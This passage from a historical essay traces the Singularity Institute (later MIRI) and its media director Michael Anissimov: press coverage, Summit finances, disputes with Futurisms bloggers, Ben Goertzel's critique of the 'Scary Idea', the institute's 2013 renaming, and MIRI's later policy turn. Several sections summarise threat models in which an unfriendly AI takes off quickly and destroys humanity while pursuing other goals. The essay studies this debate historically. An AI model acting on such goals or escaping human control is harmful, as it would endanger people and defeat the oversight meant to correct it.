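Notes from a conversation in February 2011 also suggest that Anissimov's post was modest. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the institute's staff to describe everything it was doing. According to the notes (Karnofsky 2011), they gave "evangelism" as one of the broad categories of work and named the people behind the research, the planned books and the fellowship programme. They didn't mention Anissimov, and he wasn't among the four full-time employees whose salaries they gave. Two members of the institute corrected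 the notes without adding him. An informal conversation can easily leave someone out, but the omission suggests that he worked part-time or on contract. So does his biography, which lists consulting work for over a dozen transhumanist organisations and companies since 2005.

### What the press printed

The same biography at World Transformed says that TIME, The New York Times, NPR, Scientific American, Forbes, Popular Science, Popular Mechanics, GQ and Playboy covered the institute "under Anissimov's tenure." The phrase gives the timing of the coverage but doesn't establish that he arranged any of it.

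Reporters were already coming to the Summit before Anissimov had the job. The San Francisco Chronicle had put it on the front page, and Bailey had written it up for Reason. Reinhart (2011), *SIAI*, an outsider's examination of the institute's tax filings, lists a Guardian article from November 2008 among the notable coverage. A yearly conference with famous speakers attracts reporters by itself, and Anissimov's arrival coincided with the move to New York, where many national magazines have their offices. Any increase in coverage after 2009 could have come from his work or from the move.

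Anissimov's clearest contact with a large magazine was with Popular Science, whose questions he answered for the institute. But The New Atlantis (2009) noted that the magazine's Stuart Fox was already reporting on the 2009 Summit while it was going on, and Anissimov's answers don't show that he brought Fox to the event. He can more certainly take credit for the June 2010 podcast with Socrates, since he was the guest and appeared as Media Director. It was only the second episode of a new show about the Singularity, though, so it can't have reached far beyond people who already followed the subject.

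Lev Grossman's TIME cover story, the most prominent item on the list, appeared in February 2011. MIRI dates it to 2010, probably because it described the Summit held in August of that year. Anissimov was Media Director at both times. The story centred on Kurzweil, who was already well known without SIAI's help.

Coverage also varied widely in how much of the institute's message it conveyed. After the New York Summit, Bailey again explained the problem of friendly AI and the danger that an AI might see people as matter it could turn into computing hardware. Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) instead attributed the event to "the vision of Ray Kurzweil" and opened with thinking computers, immortality and DNA nanorobots. In Forbes (2009), two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London said the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments.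 The magazine balanced their view with that of a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science, who hadn't attended and doubted that many technical people took the idea seriously.

Salamon gave the opening talk in New York, on how people might shape an intelligence explosion. The blogger for The New Atlantis called it a "fairly standard" speech about promise and peril, with much more about the promise, and didn't report its argument. So one reporter understood SIAI's central concern, while another in the same hall heard a routine opening speech. Counting magazine articles doesn't capture that difference, which should matter more to an advocate for Friendly AI than the number of articles.

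### What the Summits earned

The first two Summits were free to attend. According to Reinhart, SIAI began charging for registration and accepting sponsors in 2008. He found that the 2007 event had cost $101,577. Costs rose every year after that, but income kept pace, and in 2010 the Summit made a surplus, although he had expected a loss. He argued that because the conference covered its own costs, any donors or researchers it attracted came to the institute effectively free.

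The staff who spoke to Karnofsky in February 2011 described the Summit more cautiously, as "(slightly) revenue-positive". The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show the institute's income from "program services", which, according to Reinhart, came entirely from the Summit as of 2011.

| Year | Program-service income | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $158,891 | 17.4% |
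| 2011 | $282,134 | 29.8% |
| 2012 | $295,086 | 18.1% |
| 2013 | $1,203 | 0.1% |

This income collapsed in 2013, after the institute had sold the Summit, which suggests that nearly all of it in 2011 and 2012 came from the Summit too. But these figures are receipts, and the data don't show each Summit's costs separately. Even Reinhart's figure for 2007 combined amounts from several parts of the filing. A "slight" surplus could become a slight loss if the accounts left out some staff time, which may have been the largest cost at an organisation this small.

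The 2010 figure is surprisingly low. *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* (McCabe, 2010) advertised a ballroom with 1,100 seats and tickets from $485 for early buyers to $685 at the door. Even if none of it came from sponsors, income of $158,891 equals only about 330 early tickets. Discounts must explain some of this. Students got $100 off, and anyone could get $100 off for each full-paying friend they brought, so a student with four such friends could get in free. The institute may also have recorded part of the ticket money as donations.

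McCabe described a ticket as a tax-deductible donation and told buyers that "almost all" of it would support SIAI's research and academic work. That is hard to reconcile with the slight surplus staff described to Karnofsky, because the Summit would have been very profitable if nearly all the ticket money had been left over for research. Most of the ticket money probably paid for the conference itself.

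Reinhart thought the larger return would come later, from publicity and from attendees who met each other and went on to donate or do research. This is plausible but difficult to check. The institute's best-known backers provide little evidence either way. Thiel was already matching donations before the first Summit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a donor by February 2011 and first appears on the list of Summit speakers later that year. According to the staff, he had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and hadn't found one.

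### A visitor who didn't donate

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), posted that June, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He planned to attend the Summit in August and encouraged interested readers to do the same, but wrote that he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

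When Karnofsky interviewed the staff six months after the Summit, he brought up its speakers. He said that many impressive people had loose connections with the institute, but few of them explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as people who did. Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn and thought that talking to him might change his own mind.

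The 2010 programme supports his point about the speakers. It included the magician James Randi on scientific consensus and Irene Pepperberg, who studies animal intelligence, and neither needed a view about Friendly AI to accept the invitation. The range of speakers filled the hall and interested the magazines, but it also made a speaker's presence weak evidence of support. In January 2012 a reader asked Karnofsky whether he still held the same position on SIAI. He replied on the GiveWell blog that he still thought the subject was important, still did not consider the institute a strong place to give, and was still open to changing his mind.

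## Objections, and the end of the outreach role, 2009 to 2013

Karnofsky doubted the institute but shared its interest in AI, whereas Anissimov's most persistent opponents in these years thought transhumanists wanted the wrong future. They wrote for Futurisms, a blog that The New Atlantis launched because its editors thought transhumanist hopes could disrupt human life even if only a few came true. First Things' *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* names the founders as Charles T. Rubin, a political scientist, and Ari N. Schulman. The blog's index at The New Atlantis lists 15 posts about Anissimov.

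### Arguments with Futurisms

Anissimov began by writing on Accelerating Future that his critics wanted immortality as much as he did, but expected to get it "through magic". *looking for serious debate*, the reply from The New Atlantis, pointed out that calling an argument religious doesn't refute it, and that nobody at Futurisms had made the argument he attacked. In the comments, Anissimov admitted that his post was not a refutation and that he had been complaining about religious bioethicists in general. He asked whether the bloggers wanted to ban human enhancement or regulate it carefully, and said he favoured some version of careful regulation. But he still thought that people's religion shapes their bioethics even when they don't mention it.

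The next dispute was over "morphological freedom", the transhumanist name for a right to modify one's own body. In *On Lizardman and Liberalism*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper objected to Anders Sandberg's claim that nobody may ever overrule this right. Sandberg had said that the right requires a great deal of tolerance from society. Keiper answered that tolerance is a shared value that people have to teach and practise, so a freedom that removes all shared norms would destroy the tolerance it depends on.

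Anissimov could hardly believe that anyone would want to stop people from changing their bodies. Yet he offered Keiper a criticism he thought was better, that too much acting out of personal fantasies might harm "the harmony and continuity of society". Schulman replied that this concession was empty, because anyone who accepts that people will do as they please has already ruled out restricting them. But a society can discourage things through custom and argument without banning them, and Schulman himself wanted to discuss social norms. Another commenter thought most transhumanists would limit the freedom to change one's body where it violated other people's rights, and challenged Keiper to find one who would allow nuclear weapons inside bodies. That limit wouldn't have satisfied Keiper, who worried about damage to norms as well as to rights.

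Rubin then posted a photograph of Audrey Hepburn leaping and asked whether anybody seriously thought we could do better. Anissimov answered that judgements of goodness are "just subjective facts about the structure of our own minds", so people with enhanced minds could appreciate forms of beauty that nobody can now. He described the requirement to look and think like an ordinary human as "morphological fascism", and compared fear of mixing species with fear of mixing races. A response in The New Atlantis argued that Martin Luther King had fought for equality by appealing to the humanity that all races share, and that this appeal does not support someone who wants to create new species.

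The New Atlantis post *kitty minus kitty* extended this to animals, arguing that campaigners ask people to treat pigs kindly because pigs can suffer, not because a pig "has a right to be a pig". But this weakens the earlier reply. If the capacity to suffer is enough to give a pig a claim on us, enhanced people would presumably have the same claim whatever their species.

A commenter, Brendan Foht, found a harder problem. If goodness depends entirely on the minds people have now, what reason could they have for choosing new kinds of goodness? Anissimov could have said that people already value curiosity and love of beauty, and that these values give them a reason to want more. But Rubin could equally say that he already preferred Hepburn. The institute also relied on the idea that people are entitled to defend the values they happen to have, because Friendly AI was supposed to stop a machine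 with different values from replacing them. So Anissimov treated the fact that human values are accidental as an opportunity when he wrote about enhancement and as a mortal danger when he wrote about AI. The two positions are compatible if the difference is that people choose enhancement for themselves, but that argument depends mostly on consent, which he seems to have left out.

Anissimov's claim that "we are all transhumanists now" rested partly on religion. He wrote that Christianity and Islam are transhumanist at their base because they promise an escape from death and an upgrade to something like an angel. Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that Biblical religion is about a God who created the world and expects certain conduct from people, and that it teaches humility, while transhumanism is all about pride. Both might be strongly held guides to life, but that doesn't make them the same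 kind of thing. Rubin's answer also counts against Carrico, who joined the comments, because it denies that transhumanism could substitute for religion at all. Anissimov's claim also had a drawback for recruitment. If everyone who hopes to survive death is already a transhumanist, knowing that someone is a transhumanist doesn't help predict whether they would support SIAI.

He did make one larger concession. According to The New Atlantis, he described a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited the blog, especially an essay by Rubin, with prompting him. The post welcomed this without describing the problem, though it made fun of him for finding it "unacceptable" that rifle bullets damage the human body. He also criticized other transhumanists, though for their patience and habits rather than their aims. In October 2010 he told those waiting for technology to make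 them immortal to go for a run or a hike, and Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010), by a frequent critic of the movement, praised him for it.

The bloggers wanted the aims questioned too. When Anissimov asked readers to give at least 5 per cent of their income through a network for reducing existential risk, or to find a job through it, a New Atlantis blogger asked why that work shouldn't include criticism of transhumanism. The question has merit, because existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and somebody who thinks transhumanists would throw that potential away has reason to count their success as a risk. One commenter planned to donate to two groups critical of transhumanist technologies for that reason. Anissimov would have said that enhancement fulfils the potential, and forecasting can't settle that disagreement.

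The following day he answered the novelist Charles Stross, who had suggested that there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily. "Governments are not going to stop us," Anissimov wrote, and if one country shut the work down, "we go to another country". He did add that he would do whatever it took "within reason". The post compared him to a Bond villain and then, more seriously, to the Communists, who had stretched what counted as reasonable because they believed their goal was necessary. The comparison to the Communists is overdone for a nonprofit with a handful of staff, but SIAI was asking the public to trust it with the most dangerous technology in history, and its Media Director had just said that governments would not stop it.

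Malware had infected the server that hosted Accelerating Future before the argument over Stross, and it was still there afterwards, when Anissimov wrote that he knew nothing about viruses. Schulman, who had a computer science degree, argued in The New Atlantis that anyone who understood the basics would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing that very complex software will be "friendly", when people couldn't even keep malware off a blog. Anissimov deleted his post. Schulman's point weakens the institute's remedy much more than its warning, because building a superintelligent program looks even more dangerous if nobody can guarantee how complex software will behave.

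### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, but he wanted to build one. He had taken the title of Director of Research at SIAI around 2008, when the institute and his company Novamente paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He never directed the institute's other research, and gave up the title after SIAI dropped OpenCog. When he posted in 2010 about his current AGI work, readers influenced by SIAI told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. He replied on 29 October with the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which the IEET also published.

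The Scary Idea is that building an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear logical argument for this, so he put one together himself.

The argument begins with the range of all possible minds, most of which would not care about people. Programmers don't choose a mind at random, so the argument also depends on human values being complex and fragile. If they are, a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into something with little respect for them. A hard takeoff would leave people no time to correct the mistake. The last premise is that a hard takeoff by any AGI without a provably Friendly design is very likely to produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist. This nearly restates the conclusion, so the other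 premises have to support it.

Goertzel wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible, but he doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs.

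He also thought the demand for proof was hopeless. A proof about a real machine depends on current physics, which people may revise, and on a precise definition of "friendliness", which nobody had. He expected any efficient AGI to be somewhat unpredictable. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and, once they had a good theory, decide whether to go on to superhuman AI or pause.

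Goertzel counted a pause among the options, but near the end of the essay he wrote that humanity is "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he was right, people could learn from the experiments that AGI was too dangerous and build it anyway.

### The answers, and what outreach had left out

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Goertzel had named as another sceptic, agreed with him for different reasons. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. He thought it even less likely that a small, secretive team could prevent this with a provably friendly design. But he expected economic growth to speed up suddenly, machines to supply most future intelligence, and competition to give them values that people today would dislike. In that sense he considered a fast takeoff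 to unfriendly AI likely, but he thought that trying to prevent it, perhaps through a world government, would be worse.

On LessWrong, a commenter unconnected with SIAI put the case briefly. The commenter began with the familiar argument that an AI could keep improving itself, then argued that people can't reliably predict or control something much smarter than they are, and that it could destroy them without hating them, simply while pursuing something else. The commenter blamed cognitive biases for the failure to accept this. Goertzel found it ironic to accuse Hanson of bias, since Hanson ran a blog about overcoming it, and suggested that fear and the pleasure of belonging to an in-group could bias believers too. He then conceded more than he had in the essay, saying he strongly suspected that an AGI at the level of a smart computer scientist would undergo a hard takeoff unless its goals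 worked against it. But he had no compelling argument for this and thought nobody else did either.

In "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity", a post quoted by Kyle Munkittrick, Anissimov attributed the danger to the combination of great power with the hidden complexity of common-sense morality. He was restating the claim about fragile values, and he gave no odds. Goertzel interviewed him for H+ Magazine in April 2011, and LessWrong readers discussed the interview in *ben goertzel interviews michael anissimov*. Anissimov had asked whether people would rather base their AI on Hitler or Gandhi. One reader objected that the worst case was much stranger than Hitler. This is a good objection, because a choice between two humans leaves out the premise that most possible minds are nothing like people. The same reader thought Anissimov was right to challenge Goertzel's confidence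 that he could design an "AI nanny", a limited AGI that would protect humanity from dangerous technologies.

By the time of Goertzel's essay, SIAI had existed for ten years and held five Summits. Goertzel had spoken at them, worked with the institute and read its literature, but he still couldn't find the central argument in one place. He said people from SIAI usually told him that it was very complex and that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. An ordinary reader of Accelerating Future had little chance of finding it. Outreach had spread the conclusion much further than the reasoning, and had mostly reached people who were inclined to accept the premises. Anissimov wasn't mainly to blame, since a media director can only condense what the researchers have written down.

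Some supporters also feared that the institute was putting people off. The LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* said that the institute's staff made claims so hard to believe that they discredited the whole subject. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, admitted some harm but thought the net effect was positive. Vassar, the institute's president, considered the people it put off too irrational to be much of a loss, as the post's author understood him, even though the institute had a Media Director.

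The institute later wrote down more of its case, and its own account supports Goertzel's complaint. MIRI (2013) said its explanatory papers organised strategic ideas that had previously been available only in conversation with experts or in disorganised sources such as mailing-list archives. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director, also took up the argument with Goertzel directly. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins by listing what the two agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

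### The sale, the new name and Anissimov's departure

Singularity University, the teaching organisation that Kurzweil had announced in 2009, bought the Summit in December 2012. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called this part of the biggest shift in the institute's operations since 2006. He wrote that the institute had largely concentrated on building a movement for 12 years and now had enough supporters to "pivot to research". Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The two organisations had very different purposes but both had "Singularity" in their names, so the institute agreed to change its name "to reduce brand confusion". Anissimov had written almost four years earlier that the word "Singularity" had lost its usefulness.

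The same newsletter reported two of his last pieces as Media Director. The biologist P.Z. Myers had written that whole brain emulation, running a scanned brain as a computer program, could never work. Anissimov granted Myers's points about scanning a living brain with current technology, but argued that they didn't apply to other methods. He also answered Kevin Kelly's four-year-old essay on "thinkism", which argued that research on ageing has to wait for slow processes such as cell metabolism. Anissimov replied that a superintelligence could make up the time through better insight and by running faster experiments in parallel. Running a thousand trials at once produces more data but doesn't make any one of them finish sooner, so his reply depends largely on how far insight could replace slow trials.

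The institute became MIRI in January 2013, and Anissimov left that month, though he continued to volunteer. MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributed his departure to the sale of the Summit and "major changes" to the institute's public communications strategy. Muehlhauser thanked him for helping to build the Summit until another organisation wanted it, for teaching him the history and culture of the community, and for working hard on the institute's reorganisation in 2012. He added that Anissimov had taken on public communications "of his own accord" when he saw that nobody was doing it. The previous December's newsletter had thanked Vassar and the organiser Amy Willey by name for the Summit's success, but not Anissimov.

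The newsletter also explained that MIRI wanted a general name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The old name had attracted transhumanists but was now a handicap in recruiting researchers.

MIRI spent January to March on strategic planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders, and decided to put much less effort into outreach. It wasn't clear that more publicity would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were also talking to the public about AI, and had more prestige than MIRI. MIRI would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI instead. One problem came from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot generally prove its own proofs trustworthy. An AI that acts only on what it can prove therefore has trouble approving a successor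 that reasons in the same way.

Mathematical research also avoided the difficulty that the outreach had failed to overcome, because a mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem without believing that AI will kill everyone, or caring whether it will. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog. Small workshops cost only about $5,000 each.

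### MIRI's return to the public

Eleven years after Anissimov left, MIRI reversed the decision. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, but that the release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

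MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the argument in a single document, as Goertzel had asked. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. If researchers build it with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In 2010 Goertzel had been glad that so few people believed the Scary Idea. The argument in *The Problem* is close to that idea, but it relies on present technical understanding instead of the missing proof.

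Parts of the case have barely changed since Anissimov's early essay. *The Problem* describes transistors as at least ten million times faster than neurons, about the same ratio he gave. But in 2009 he thought superintelligence might take decades or longer, while MIRI would now be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

The institute's request to its audience has changed most. In 2004 SIAI asked transhumanists for money to build the first AGI and advertised cures for disease as a benefit. MIRI now asks voters and governments to stop anyone from building it, although Anissimov had considered such bans infeasible and had told Stross that governments wouldn't stop the institute. Some of the transhumanism remains. In 2004 SIAI preferred AI to brain implants, but Yudkowsky and Soares now think that people should first enhance their own intelligence, perhaps by uploading their minds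 to computers, and leave it to the resulting smarter humans to make AI safe.
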